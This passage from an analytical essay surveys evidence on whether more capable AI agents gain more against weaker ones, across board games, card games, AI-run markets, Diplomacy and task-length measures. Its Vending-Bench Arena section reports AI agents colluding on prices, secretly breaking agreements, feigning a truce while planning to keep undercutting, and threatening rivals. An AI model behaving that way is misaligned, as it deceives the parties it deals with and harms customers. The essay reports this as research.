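The choice of opponents can also distort ratings. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the ratings of unchanged programs could shift considerably when other programs joined or left the pool. Neumann and Gros tested for this by rating their Connect Four agents against deliberately weakened versions of the solver instead of against each other. The exponent for network size hardly changed, so the choice of opponents does not explain that curve.

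If the game still has room for better play and the raw results are flat too, the player has probably stopped improving. Researchers can confirm this by changing something other than the input that was rising, such as the training settings, the size of the network or the whole design. In Oware, new settings were enough to beat the old peak. AlphaZero's rating in Go and chess barely rose late in training. Neumann and Gros suggest that, if their scaling law carries over to those games, its networks may have been up to a hundred times too small for the compute used to train them. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that AlphaZero nonetheless surpassed the leading conventional programs of its time in chess and shogi, though by a smaller margin in chess, where a large community had been improving engines for decades.

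Fog of War chess, in which players cannot see the whole board, is a harder case. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) reports tests that doubled the program Obscuro's thinking time seven times, from a sixteenth of a second to eight seconds, with 10,000 games for each doubling. The version with more time scored 56.4 per cent at the first doubling and 52.4 per cent at the last, so its advantage fell from about 45 rating points to 17. Draws don't explain the fall, because they made up only 9 to 16 per cent of games and the advantage shrinks by about as much without them. Luck might explain it, because even a perfect player sometimes loses when it can't see what its opponent is doing. Obscuro's search might also have reached its limit, and matches between copies of the same program can't separate these two explanations.

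### Making the game harder

When a plateau comes from perfect play or from draws, a harder version of the game lets the stronger program win more often again. For example, if one Hex program has exactly enough training compute for perfect play on an 8×8 board and another has seven times as much, they will be equally good on that board, and the 8×8 results alone would make the extra compute look useless. If both train for the 9×9 board, each with the same compute as before, only the one with more compute reaches perfect play, and on Jones's slope it should win about 92 per cent of their games.

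Chess matches can start from an opening that favours one side, which is easier than enlarging the board. From a balanced opening, two very strong engines will usually draw both games of a pair. If White instead starts with an advantage close to the border between a draw and a win, and the engines swap colours after the first game, the better engine may win with White and draw with Black. It then scores 75 per cent, a lead of about 190 Elo points, although neither engine has changed. If the opening is too lopsided, White wins both games and the score is level again. rebel13.nl suggests unbalanced but playable openings for future engine matches, and Stockfish's developers already use them in testing.

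In odds chess, the engine starts without one of its pieces, such as a knight or even the queen. According to *Search-contempt* (2025), even the top engines could not consistently beat strong human players (those rated above 2,000) at such odds before 2023. Specially trained networks then made the engine Leela Chess Zero much stronger at odds chess, and a new search method raised its rating against people online by another 150 points. With the older method, more search helped only up to a point. Beyond that, extra search made Leela play more like the best engines in ordinary chess, which are weaker at odds chess, and no longer improved its ability to beat humans from a bad position.

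### How quickly did programs pass the human range?

A sceptic can point out that each further gain requires multiplying the compute, which no plausible budget can sustain for long. On the Hex slope, gaining 1,000 rating points takes a hundredfold increase in compute. At the rate of the last tenfold increase in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, the same gain would take more than seven further tenfold increases, and that rate was falling.

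But the human range is narrow compared with the range of compute engineers have covered. Assuming Houdini 3 played at a rating of about 3,200 with its full budget, it played at about 1,280, roughly the level of a casual club player, when it searched 2,000 positions per move. With 512,000 positions, it reached about 2,910, slightly above world champion Garry Kasparov's rating in 1997. (Human and engine ratings come from different pools of players, so the comparison is approximate.) Going from casual player to world champion took eight doublings of the number of positions searched, and the next three doublings added almost 300 points.

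Better software shortened the distance further. The chess machine Belle had a rating of about 2,300 in the early 1980s, and IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue did not beat Kasparov until 1997. Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016, would have played at Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1994, according to an estimate based on running it with less and less compute. On 2020 hardware it played at about 3,400. In Go, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016. By the end of 2017, AlphaZero had surpassed that version after learning only from games against itself.

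These two readings are compatible, because the slope determines how much computing power the next gain takes, and the position of the best humans determines how much room is left above them. In chess and Go, human skill had levelled off far below what is possible, so the best human level is not a natural ceiling. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, any attentive adult already plays perfectly, so a supercomputer can do no better. The dispute over returns to intelligence is partly about which of these games business, politics and war resemble, and data from board games can't answer that.

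### From playing strength to power

Within games, the curves are strong evidence that skill grows with computing power. More compute brought more skill across several games and many orders of magnitude, at a rate that researchers could often predict. The exceptions in Oware and Craftax show that the rate depends on the game and on the training method. All of these programs had a perfect simulator of their task. AlphaZero can play as many practice games as its computing power allows, and it always learns correctly who won. Nobody can practise a trade negotiation or a military campaign like that, so more compute may improve skill much less there.

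The curves provide much less evidence about the outcomes link. A chess win is worth one point however well it is played, and going by their ratings, Stockfish 8 would already take about 96 per cent of the points against Kasparov, leaving little for a stronger engine to gain. Outside games, a more capable agent might find more to gain, and its rivals might form an alliance against it, change the rules or refuse to take part.

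Odds chess is a partial exception, since it measures how many pieces a given lead in skill can replace. That is closer to the question of whether a clever AI system with few resources could defeat people who have many. In chess, skill can make up for a surprising amount of material, at least against people who have no engine of their own. But a chess program can't carry the pieces it captures into its next game, whereas a company or an army that wins one contest often enters the next with more money or territory.

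## How much does a more capable agent gain against a weaker one?

When two AI agents bargain or play cards against each other, the more capable one usually does better, but its advantage varies widely. In an office marketplace, the advantage was a few dollars per item. In newly invented card games, it was small in easy games and several chips per deal in hard ones. These contests are better evidence about the outcomes link than chess ratings are, because the agents face an opponent in a situation they have never practised, and in one case they competed for real goods.

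### A market run by AI agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which AI agents traded real goods, whereas most research on negotiation between AI agents uses imaginary ones. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let AI agents trade their belongings for a week. An AI model interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices, and the answers became their agent's instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the office chat system without consulting anyone.

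The market ran four times in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two runs, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. People actually exchanged goods after only one of the all-Opus runs, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

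In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku, a large difference given that the average agent made between five and six deals per run. For the same item, an Opus seller also received $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12 and the mean about $20, so each advantage was roughly an eighth of the mean price. The same person sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 with Opus as the selling agent and for $38 with Haiku.

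Several other comparisons were not statistically significant. An item was about seven percentage points more likely to sell with an Opus agent, but this narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.057). Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to sales or prices. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 preferred the Haiku run, which could easily be chance. Satisfaction with individual deals hardly differed, and fairness ratings were practically identical. So people with the weaker agent got worse deals but apparently didn't notice, and someone who doesn't notice has no reason to switch to a better agent.

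The price estimates are less reliable than the deal counts. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the agents chose whom to trade with, so Opus may have gotten better prices partly by finding more eager customers rather than by bargaining better. The raw averages are even more misleading. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 that the same-item comparison attributes to the buyer's model, so much of it probably comes from differences in the items sold.

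A better price is a strategic return in the strict sense, because every dollar the seller gains comes from the buyer. The extra deals are harder to classify. A good agent might find trades that nobody else would have, or it might get to the snowboard before someone else's agent does. The real all-Opus run produced 186 deals, while the other three runs averaged 199, so better agents did not obviously increase the total. Opus users may therefore have made some of their two extra deals at the expense of people with Haiku.

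### Card games that no model has seen before

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) compared more models, using a program that invents two-player betting games. In one game, each player gets ten chips and three cards from a deck of eight, and may peek at one of the opponent's cards at a 50 per cent risk of paying a chip. A pair of jacks adds points at the end, and every king subtracts some. Because the games are new, a model cannot have memorised how to play them, though it can use general knowledge of poker or bluffing.

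Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches across 50 of these games. Each match was a single deal, and the models kept no memory between matches. They played every deal twice, swapping seats, so that neither model benefited from better cards. A model's rating is the number of chips per game by which it beats the average model, counting both its winnings and its opponent's losses.

GPT-6 Astra came first and Llama 3.3 70B last, 3.3 chips per game behind. Llama was an outlier, as the second-worst model, Qwen 3.5, was only 1.3 chips per game behind Astra. The table shows how the ratings of five of the models changed with the difficulty of the game.

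| Games | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen 3.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 16 | −0.03 | +0.21 | +0.21 | −0.15 | −1.32 |
| Middle 17 | +0.77 | +0.63 | +0.14 | −0.51 | −2.53 |
| Hardest 17 | +1.29 | +1.05 | +0.13 | −1.01 | −3.68 |

On the easiest games, every model except Llama does about equally well. On the eight hardest, the gap between the best and worst models grows to 5.6 chips, 1.7 times the gap over all fifty games. The gap between Astra and Qwen more than doubles, so the increase is not due to Llama.

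One reason to discount the figure of 1.7 is that Shadarevian and colleagues built their difficulty score partly from the models' results, so it favours games that spread the models apart. To check this, they picked eight games by how much the best move depends on later play and unseen cards, a measure that doesn't use the models' results. The gap on those games was 5.2 chips, still 1.6 times as wide.

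The other reason is that hard games may have bigger swings. Two chips mean less in a game where players routinely win or lose ten than in one where they win or lose three. When the researchers divided each game's results by the typical swing under random play, the ratio fell to 1.35. Dividing by the swing in the tournament itself lowered it to 1.12, but that probably overcorrects, because differences in skill cause some of that swing. So the gap does seem to widen with difficulty, but much less than the raw chip counts suggest.

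### Why didn't the newest model pull ahead?

GPT-6 Astra scores much higher than GPT-5.4 on general tests of capability, yet it led by only 0.08 chips per game, well within the margin of error. The top six models' results overlapped even on the hardest games. Someone who thinks returns to intelligence diminish could take this as directly showing that they run out near the frontier.

A ceiling better explains the results in the easier games. A two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss has an equilibrium strategy that no opponent can beat on average once both have played both seats. Shadarevian and colleagues computed this strategy for 27 of the 50 games and had ten models play against it. The five frontier models broke even, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. Astra chose a move as good as any other against the equilibrium player in 99.1 per cent of its decisions,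 so a superintelligence could not have done noticeably better against that opponent.

Astra could have done better against weak opponents, because an equilibrium player avoids losing but doesn't take full advantage of its opponents' mistakes. In one easy three-card game, Astra correctly worked out that a player holding the jack should bluff 9 times out of 13. Llama called every time, so Astra lost six chips per bluff and finished almost a chip per game below the average model. GPT-5.4 worked out the same equilibrium but folded its queen whenever the opponent bet, which was the right choice because hardly any players in the tournament bluffed. Astra could not have deduced that Llama always calls, however well it reasoned. It would have needed to see Llama play a few hands first, which the format didn't allow.

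It is unclear how much a more capable agent gains on the hardest games. Astra led GPT-5.4 by 0.30 chips on the eight hardest games, but it played relatively few matches. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, its true lead could be anywhere from about −0.4 to +1.0 chips. GPT-5.4 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 1.1 chips on the same games, so the data are compatible with Astra gaining nothing over GPT-5.4 or gaining nearly as much as GPT-5.4 gained over Gemini 2.5 Pro. These games are also too large to solve on one machine, so nobody knows how much better than the best players an agent could play.

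Another possibility is that Astra improved mainly at things card games don't require, such as advanced mathematics. Six more games that the researchers built with the same software, including a market and a negotiation, provide some support for this. A model's rating in the betting games predicted its rank in the new games very well (a rank correlation of 0.95), and the prediction remained strong after the researchers controlled for scores on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes about chatbot answers. Strategic skill seems to be partly separate from what the leaderboard measures, so a model's general capability could jump without an equal jump in its strategic skill.

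The tie is weak evidence for the view that returns to intelligence diminish. But in the easier betting games, as in noughts and crosses, extra intelligence helps only against people who play badly.

### Bigger models that do worse

*Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's size does not reliably predict its strategic success. Ten models with between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters played five classic one-round games, 300 times for each pairing. The correlation between size and payoff was 0.37, but with only ten models, the true correlation could easily be zero or twice as high.

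The results differ so much between games that the average isn't very informative. In Cournot duopoly, two firms each decide how much to produce, and the more they produce in total, the lower the price. Larger models tended to do better there (a correlation of 0.66), and the largest, Llama 3.3 70B, did best. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best policy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. An agent that knows this gains nothing from being more intelligent. Granite 4.1 3B always bid exactly that value and got the top score, ahead of models more than ten times its size.

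In the game of Chicken, the models' habits affected their scores more than their size did. Two drivers race towards each other, and the worst outcome is that neither swerves. The 8-billion-parameter Granite model drove straight on in 96 per cent of rounds and scored 70 out of 100, while the smaller and larger Granite models always swerved and scored about 87. The models had picked up these different habits in training, so the scores don't show that intelligence first hurts and then helps.

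Parameter count is also a poor stand-in for capability. Llama 3.3 70B was the largest of these ten models, but it finished last by a wide margin in the betting-game tournament, far behind a newer model less than half its size. Mammadli and colleagues tested no frontier models, so their result provides little evidence about returns above the human level. It is mostly a reason not to plot returns against model size.

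They also point out that the choice of game matters. When players approach equilibrium in a zero-sum game, their payoffs become indistinguishable, as happened in the easier betting games. Games in which both sides can gain or lose together often have many equilibria with very different payoffs, so a player can still gain by steering the other towards a favourable one. Most business deals and treaties are of this kind.

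### Writing programs that compete

An agent can also compete by writing a program that plays for it. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) used twelve games from an annual programming competition at Tsinghua University and 1,920 programs submitted by human contestants. Seven AI agents each read the rules, wrote a program, studied replays of its matches and revised it. Each agent could run up to 128 test matches against individual opponents and 16 evaluations against the whole field.

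The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, reached first place in six of the twelve games, and no agent reached it in the other six. Rule length seems to matter. Someone topped the human ladder in five of the six games with the shortest rules, but in only one of the six with the longest. (Long rules don't necessarily make a game deep. By the same measure, the rules of Go are shorter than those of any of the twelve games.)

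The failures in the complicated games are not evidence that returns diminish there. Human programs still ranked above the AI ones, so better play was possible but the agents weren't yet good enough to find it. The differences between agents were often large in these games too. In AntWar2, which has the longest rules, Opus 5.5 came fifth and the weakest of the seven agents came 34th.

The differences were also large in some simpler games. Opus 5.5 finished SnakeGo rated 695 points above the next-best agent, which corresponds to an expected score of 98 per cent. In Rollman, all seven agents came first, but the researchers stopped each run as soon as it reached first place, so these results cannot show how far ahead the best agent could have got.

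More practice did not make up for lack of skill. Yang and colleagues tripled the budget of one agent, GLM-5.3, in four games where it had done poorly. It didn't improve in two of them and gained 50 and 140 rating points in the others. Different experience sometimes helped more. When the agent studied matches between other people's programs instead of its own, it rose from 26th place to 15th in a game called Miracle but fell from 5th to 19th in AntWar.

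Opus 5.5 used a different software framework from the other six agents, so part of its lead may come from the framework. The human programs were also fixed, whereas in a live competition their programmers could have responded to a strong newcomer.

### Can knowing the opponent replace skill?

A lead in intelligence is worth less if a weaker agent can compensate by learning how its opponent thinks. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tested this with game-playing programs whose code the AI models could not see. The models watched a hidden program play, could design opponents to test its reactions, and then tried to write a program that behaved the same way. The best model, GPT-5, closed 72 per cent of the distance between a simple starter program's moves and the hidden program's, while the worst closed 34 per cent.

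Five models then wrote programs to beat a hidden target, given either the rules of the game alone, a reconstruction of the target's code, or the code itself. Win rates rose in that order for every model, and the models that did worst with the rules alone gained the most from the extra information. Stronger models often found a good counter-strategy by themselves after a few rounds of play, so they needed it less.

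Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because a model that already wins most of its games has little left to gain. Bad luck in the rules-only condition also lowers a model's starting point and inflates its apparent gain.

The betting-game tournament included a similar test, with a different result. Shadarevian and colleagues had models play against fixed strategy programs, sometimes with the program's strategy written out in the prompt. Models gained about 0.7 chips per game on average from seeing the strategy, a little more than GPT-5.4's entire lead over the average model. But there was no sign that weaker models benefited more. On five solved games, scored from 0 for the worst possible response to the program to 1 for the best, GPT-5.4 rose from 0.81 to about 1 when it could see the strategy. Llama could not work out how to use the strategy and stayed at 0.53.

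So information can replace skill only for an agent that is good enough to use it. The weaker side may catch up if a third party gives both sides each other's plans, but if each side has to infer those plans from the other's behaviour, the more capable agent will usually learn more and extend its lead. Stronger target programs were no harder to reconstruct than weaker ones, which is encouraging for the weaker side. But these programs never adapted or tried to hide what they were doing, and a capable opponent with something to lose would do both.

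### Two points do not make a curve

Project Deal shows that Opus 4.5 got better prices than Haiku 4.5. It cannot show whether a model as far above Opus as Opus is above Haiku would gain another $2.68 per sale, $10, or nothing, because any of the curves in this dispute can pass through two points. The betting-game tournament has twelve models, but its ratings measure the outcome. To plot returns, researchers would have to compare those ratings with a separate measure of capability, such as one of the indices discussed earlier.

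Differences in training are a problem even when there are many models, since one may have had more training in negotiation. Varying how long a single model thinks avoids this, because everything the model has learned stays the same. Shadarevian and colleagues tried this with four models, and all four won more when they thought for longer, gaining between 0.06 and 0.53 extra chips per game. Only the largest gain was statistically significant, and it came from just three games.

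The stakes in all these contests were tiny. A person won't hire a better negotiator to avoid losing $3 on a bag of ping-pong balls, but a company about to lose a $3 billion contract would, and it might also ask a court or a government for help. Returns outside the experiments could therefore be smaller than the measured ones. Small stakes can also hide returns, because an agent with a $100 budget can't win much, however well it bargains. Every card game started with a fresh stack of chips, and no agent could use its winnings to buy more thinking time or a better model, so none of these experiments could have detected compounding.

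## Does the advantage survive when many agents compete?

An AI agent that would beat each of its rivals one at a time can still lose when they act together. The rivals can form an alliance, copy what the agent does well, or refuse to deal with it. But a more capable agent may also be better at forming alliances and at breaking up its rivals' alliances. Project Deal's market had 69 agents, but every sale was between two of them, and GENSTRAT's card games had two players. Experiments with three or more direct competitors are rarer, and few change one agent's capability while keeping its opponents the same.

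### Two against one

Suppose agents A, B and C fight over a prize. A has a force of 3, and B and C have 2 each. A side's chance of winning is its share of the squared forces, since a larger side can often concentrate its efforts on a smaller one. A then wins 9 / (9 + 4), or 69 per cent, of its duels with B or C. If B and C combine, A's chance drops to 9 / (9 + 16), or 36 per cent. The table shows what happens as A gets stronger.

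| A's force | A's chance against B alone | A's chance against B and C together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69% | 36% |
| 4 | 80% | 50% |
| 5 | 86% | 61% |
| 6 | 90% | 69% |

The coalition is no longer more likely to win once A has twice the force of either member. Against five such allies, A would need five times the force of each. Bad coordination also helps A. If B and C waste a quarter of their joint force because they don't trust each other, A has an even chance of winning with its original force of 3.

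The coalition makes A much less likely to win, but it doesn't make extra capability less valuable. Raising A's capability from 3 to 4 increases its chance of winning by 11 percentage points against B alone and by 14 against the coalition.

A can also try to negotiate its way into an alliance. If all three fight separately, B and C each have a 24 per cent chance of winning. If B and C ally and split the prize, they each expect 32 per cent of it. But A could offer B an alliance against C, which would win 86 per cent of the time, and promise B 40 per cent of the winnings. B would then expect 34 per cent of the prize, and A would expect 52 per cent instead of 36. C can respond with a better offer to B, and A can top that. However the three divide the prize, some pair could always do better by breaking away together. Which alliance forms depends on factors these odds don't include, such as who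 makes the first offer and whom the others trust, and a capable agent might be good at moving first and earning trust.

### Competing vending machines

The startup Andon Labs runs a contest called Vending-Bench Arena, in which several AI models operate vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. Each agent negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and handles complaints, and its goal is to make more money than the others. The agents can email each other, trade goods, send money and report each other to the management. They know their competitors are AI systems, but not which models they are, because each agent has a human pseudonym.

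In July 2026 the contestants were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, Sol came first with about $7,400, Opus 5 second with about $7,000 and Kimi third with about $3,200. Some reports, including Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), put Opus 5 first with $11,182, but that figure is the model's average over five runs of the single-player version, Vending-Bench 2, where it topped the leaderboard.

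The model that was best at running a vending machine alone did not win when it had rivals. This is the Arena's strongest evidence that competition can cancel out an advantage, but it is still weak evidence. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports six runs, few enough that a $400 gap could easily be luck. The two weaker contestants also didn't gang up on Opus 5. If anything, Kimi was the victim, since Opus 5 dropped an agreement with Kimi and kept quiet about it for a week, while both competitors undercut Kimi's prices.

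In two earlier rounds, newer models lost to older ones. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 finished behind GPT-5.5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Twelve days later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, although it set a record on Blueprint-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning.

Both losers had also done worse than Opus 4.7 in the single-player version, so these results shouldn't be read as cases of the weak uniting against the strong. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and often left its machine mostly empty. It also charged far more for a Coke than its competitors and wouldn't lower the price when sales stopped, justifying the price as "premium positioning". Apparently a model can improve in general while getting worse at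 running a shop. The Fable result rests on five runs, and if two models were equally good, one or the other would finish ahead in all five about 6 per cent of the time.

### Why the price agreements broke down

The Arena is more informative about how alliances form and fail. In a February 2026 round, according to the unofficial site Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded all three competitors to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. In the July round, Sol proposed a minimum drink price of $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026).

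The drinks cost sellers $1.50 each, so a seller who kept to the agreed price of $2.15 made 65 cents per bottle. If three sellers share the customers equally, each makes an average of about 22 cents per customer in the market. But customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, so a seller who charges $2.14 gets nearly all of them and makes about 64 cents per customer. Until the others notice and cut their prices too, a day of cheating earns almost as much as three days of keeping the agreement, or almost ten days if there are ten sellers. An alliance against a strong competitor has a similar weakness, because each additional member might defect.

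Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation, then matched its lower price, and Sol asked the management to punish Opus 5 for it. The management did nothing, because every report in that round got the same automatic reply. Opus 5 later offered a truce in the price war but, according to its internal reasoning, planned to keep undercutting on the most profitable products. Over the round it broke 11 agreements, against two for Sol and one for Kimi. Opus 5 finished second, so there is no clear sign that breaking agreements helped it, though nobody knows how it would have done had it kept them.

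Some agents tried to make their rivals dependent on them. Opus 5 became a wholesaler and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Fable 5 had planned something similar in June. Opus 4.8 used an existing alliance to threaten a competitor, saying that it and its ally had "far deeper reserves" and would outlast the competitor in a price war. This is the two-against-one example in practice, but here the threat came from a model that did badly in the Arena.

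Seeking alliances also doesn't make a model good at them. In the June round, Fable 5 started every price agreement, Opus 4.8 joined when invited, and GPT-5.5 always declined, yet Fable 5 came last. In other business simulations, Andon Labs found that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a difference that large would occur about one time in ten.

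### When every agent becomes more sophisticated

A successful price agreement benefits the sellers as a group and harms their customers, while a seller who breaks it gains at the group's expense. Researchers studying returns to intelligence therefore have to specify whose gain they are measuring. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) measured both the group's result and the individuals' scores.

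Seven agents repeatedly decided whether to use a shared resource, such as charging points, that had room for one to six of them. An agent scored a point if it used the resource when there was enough room, or if it held back when there wasn't, and otherwise lost a point. Agents could see how many had tried to use it in recent rounds but not how much room there was. In the simplest population, each agent flipped a weighted coin. In the most sophisticated, agents ran different language models, learned from experience how much to trust their model's predictions, and formed groups with agents that behaved like them.

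The result depended on the ratio of capacity to population. The coin-flippers overloaded the resource least often when it had room for less than about half the agents. Above that, the sophisticated populations almost never overloaded it, and the coin-flippers did worse. Johnson explains this by group size, since the seven agents usually split into two opposing groups of three and one loner. If a group of three all try at once, they overload a resource with room for two but not one with room for four. Johnson therefore recommends identical cheap software for seven electric cars that share two charging points, and diverse learning models if they share five.

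With room for only one agent, the most sophisticated population overloaded the resource in 91.5 per cent of rounds. Yet the agents that trusted their model's predictions scored in 84.2 per cent of rounds, which Johnson describes as individuals profiting while the group fails. Agents also score by staying away when the resource is overloaded. Since it had room in only 8.5 per cent of rounds, these agents must have earned their point by staying away in at least 75.7 per cent of rounds. In those rounds, they were right to avoid a crowded charging point, but they didn't get to charge. That is hardly a strategic return in the sense used in this dispute, because they obtained nothing that the other agents wanted.

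The comparison behind the title also has a problem: the coin-flippers' coins were weighted by the ratio of capacity to population, which none of the language-model agents knew. With room for two out of seven, for example, each coin-flipper tried two-sevenths of the time. With room for one, such coin-flippers overload the resource in only about 26 per cent of rounds. Much of their advantage may come from having been given the right ratio rather than from being simple.

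Johnson ran 500 rounds with each of 20 random seeds for every setting, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. But the language models were tiny, with 124 million to 410 million parameters, and the populations varied in diversity, learning and awareness of groups rather than in general capability. Johnson does cite a test by Mori and colleagues in which GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the same game and did worse than the small models.

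Even if that result holds up, it concerns what happens when every agent improves. A group of better agents can produce a worse outcome for the group, while a single better agent among average ones can still outperform the others. To test for that individual advantage, Johnson would have to replace one of the seven agents with a better one and leave the other six unchanged.

### Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy is a natural way to test this. Seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War and compete for territories called supply centres. They negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. Players start with roughly equal forces, so they struggle to make progress without an ally.

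In 2022, Meta announced CICERO, a program that combined a language model with a planning system to play Diplomacy, a seven-player game designed around alliances. Meta reported that over 40 games in an anonymous online league, CICERO's average score was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its human opponents, and that it ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game. An equal share among seven players would be 14.3 per cent. If each player's chance of winning is proportional to their strength, CICERO was about twice as strong as a typical opponent. That would win about two-thirds of two-player games, but against six opponents it earned only about a quarter of the points. CICERO's advantage therefore survived among many players, but it was a single program built for Diplomacy, and its results can't show what a still more capable player would have gained.

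*SPIN-Bench* (2025) later tested general-purpose language models, including GPT-4o and o1, against different numbers of opponents, running each set-up with and without negotiation. This is a good way to measure how much of a model's success comes from talking. It is less useful for measuring how extra opponents affect a leader, because the tested model also started with fewer resources when it faced more opponents. It controlled three countries against one opponent and two countries against two opponents.

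*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) comes closest to the experiment this question needs because it varies the model while holding the other players fixed, which neither the Arena nor Johnson's study does. It evaluated 16 models and had selected ones play France in 20 games each against the same set of opponents. Larger models did best, though smaller ones played adequately. Twenty games is a small sample, so a model that won three could have a true win rate anywhere between about 3 and 38 per cent.

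A player's score is the year it survives to, plus the supply centres it holds at that point, plus a bonus for winning early. Surviving another year therefore counts as much as taking another supply centre, and a cautious player can do well without taking much from anyone. Supply centres alone would be a better measure of strategic returns, since their number is fixed and every player wants more.

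None of these contests gave the weaker players a fair chance to unite against the most capable one, because they weren't told who that was. CICERO played anonymously, and the vending agents used pseudonyms. A Diplomacy player can see who is ahead on the board, but by then the leader may be too strong to stop. Researchers could repeat the games with France and, in half of them, tell its opponents that France is the strongest negotiator. If France's results hardly changed, alliances would look like a weak defence against a more capable agent. If its lead disappeared, much would depend on whether a capable AI system could hide its ability.

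## Does more capability bring longer tasks within reach?

The length of software task that the best AI agents complete half the time has doubled every few months. This could happen even while their accuracy on each step improves more and more slowly. It is less clear whether the ability to complete longer tasks brings strategic returns, because almost none of the tasks researchers use involve an opponent.

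### Fewer mistakes, longer tasks

Suppose again that the steps of a task are independent and a single mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right with probability p then finishes n steps with probability pⁿ. Setting this to one half and solving for n gives the length that the agent completes half the time:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

This formula gives the 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9 per cent mentioned earlier. When accuracy is high, n is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the task length. Raising accuracy from 50 to 60 per cent only lengthens the task from 1 step to 1.4, while raising it from 99.8 to 99.9 per cent adds almost 350 steps.

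*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of short questions can make progress look slower than it is. Going from 99 to 99.5 to 99.75 per cent accuracy looks like a slowdown on such a test, but each improvement doubles the length of task a model can complete.

However, the formula doesn't explain why error rates would keep halving. If each halving took ten times as much computing power, task length would grow only as compute to the power 0.3. The returns to compute would then diminish sharply, even if a chart of task length over time looked impressive.

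### Mistakes that cause more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues also tested how long language models can follow a plan when they are given the plan and all the knowledge they need. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

All but the smallest models almost always got the first turn right. But by turn 15, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half its attempts. Its average accuracy per turn must therefore have been below 96 per cent. With a steady accuracy of 99 per cent, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. Larger models lasted longer, and the gains from size didn't seem to shrink, though each model family had at most four sizes to compare.

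To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. Even with a fully correct history, models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, apparently because the text had become long. They did worse still as the share of wrong answers rose. Models with over 200 billion parameters handled the long text well but still made more mistakes when the history contained mistakes, possibly because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with errors.

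Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. The Qwen3 reasoning models were about as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models add up many more words in a single turn. With at least 80 per cent accuracy, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 could handle 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, these lengths imply that Gemini made one mistake in about 540 steps and GPT-5 one in about 9,800. Those per-step accuracies, 99.8 and 99.99 per cent, would look almost the same on most charts, but GPT-5 could handle a task 18 times as long.

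A spreadsheet could do this task perfectly. Sinha and colleagues call success at it necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. They also counted an attempt as failed after one mistake, whereas a programming agent can often run its code, see that something is broken and fix it.

### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, a measure based on more realistic work. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. AI agents then attempt each task several times, and METR fits a curve relating an agent's success rate to the human time. The 50 per cent horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent success rate. It measures task difficulty rather than the agent's working time, which is typically several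 times shorter than a person's on tasks the agent completes.

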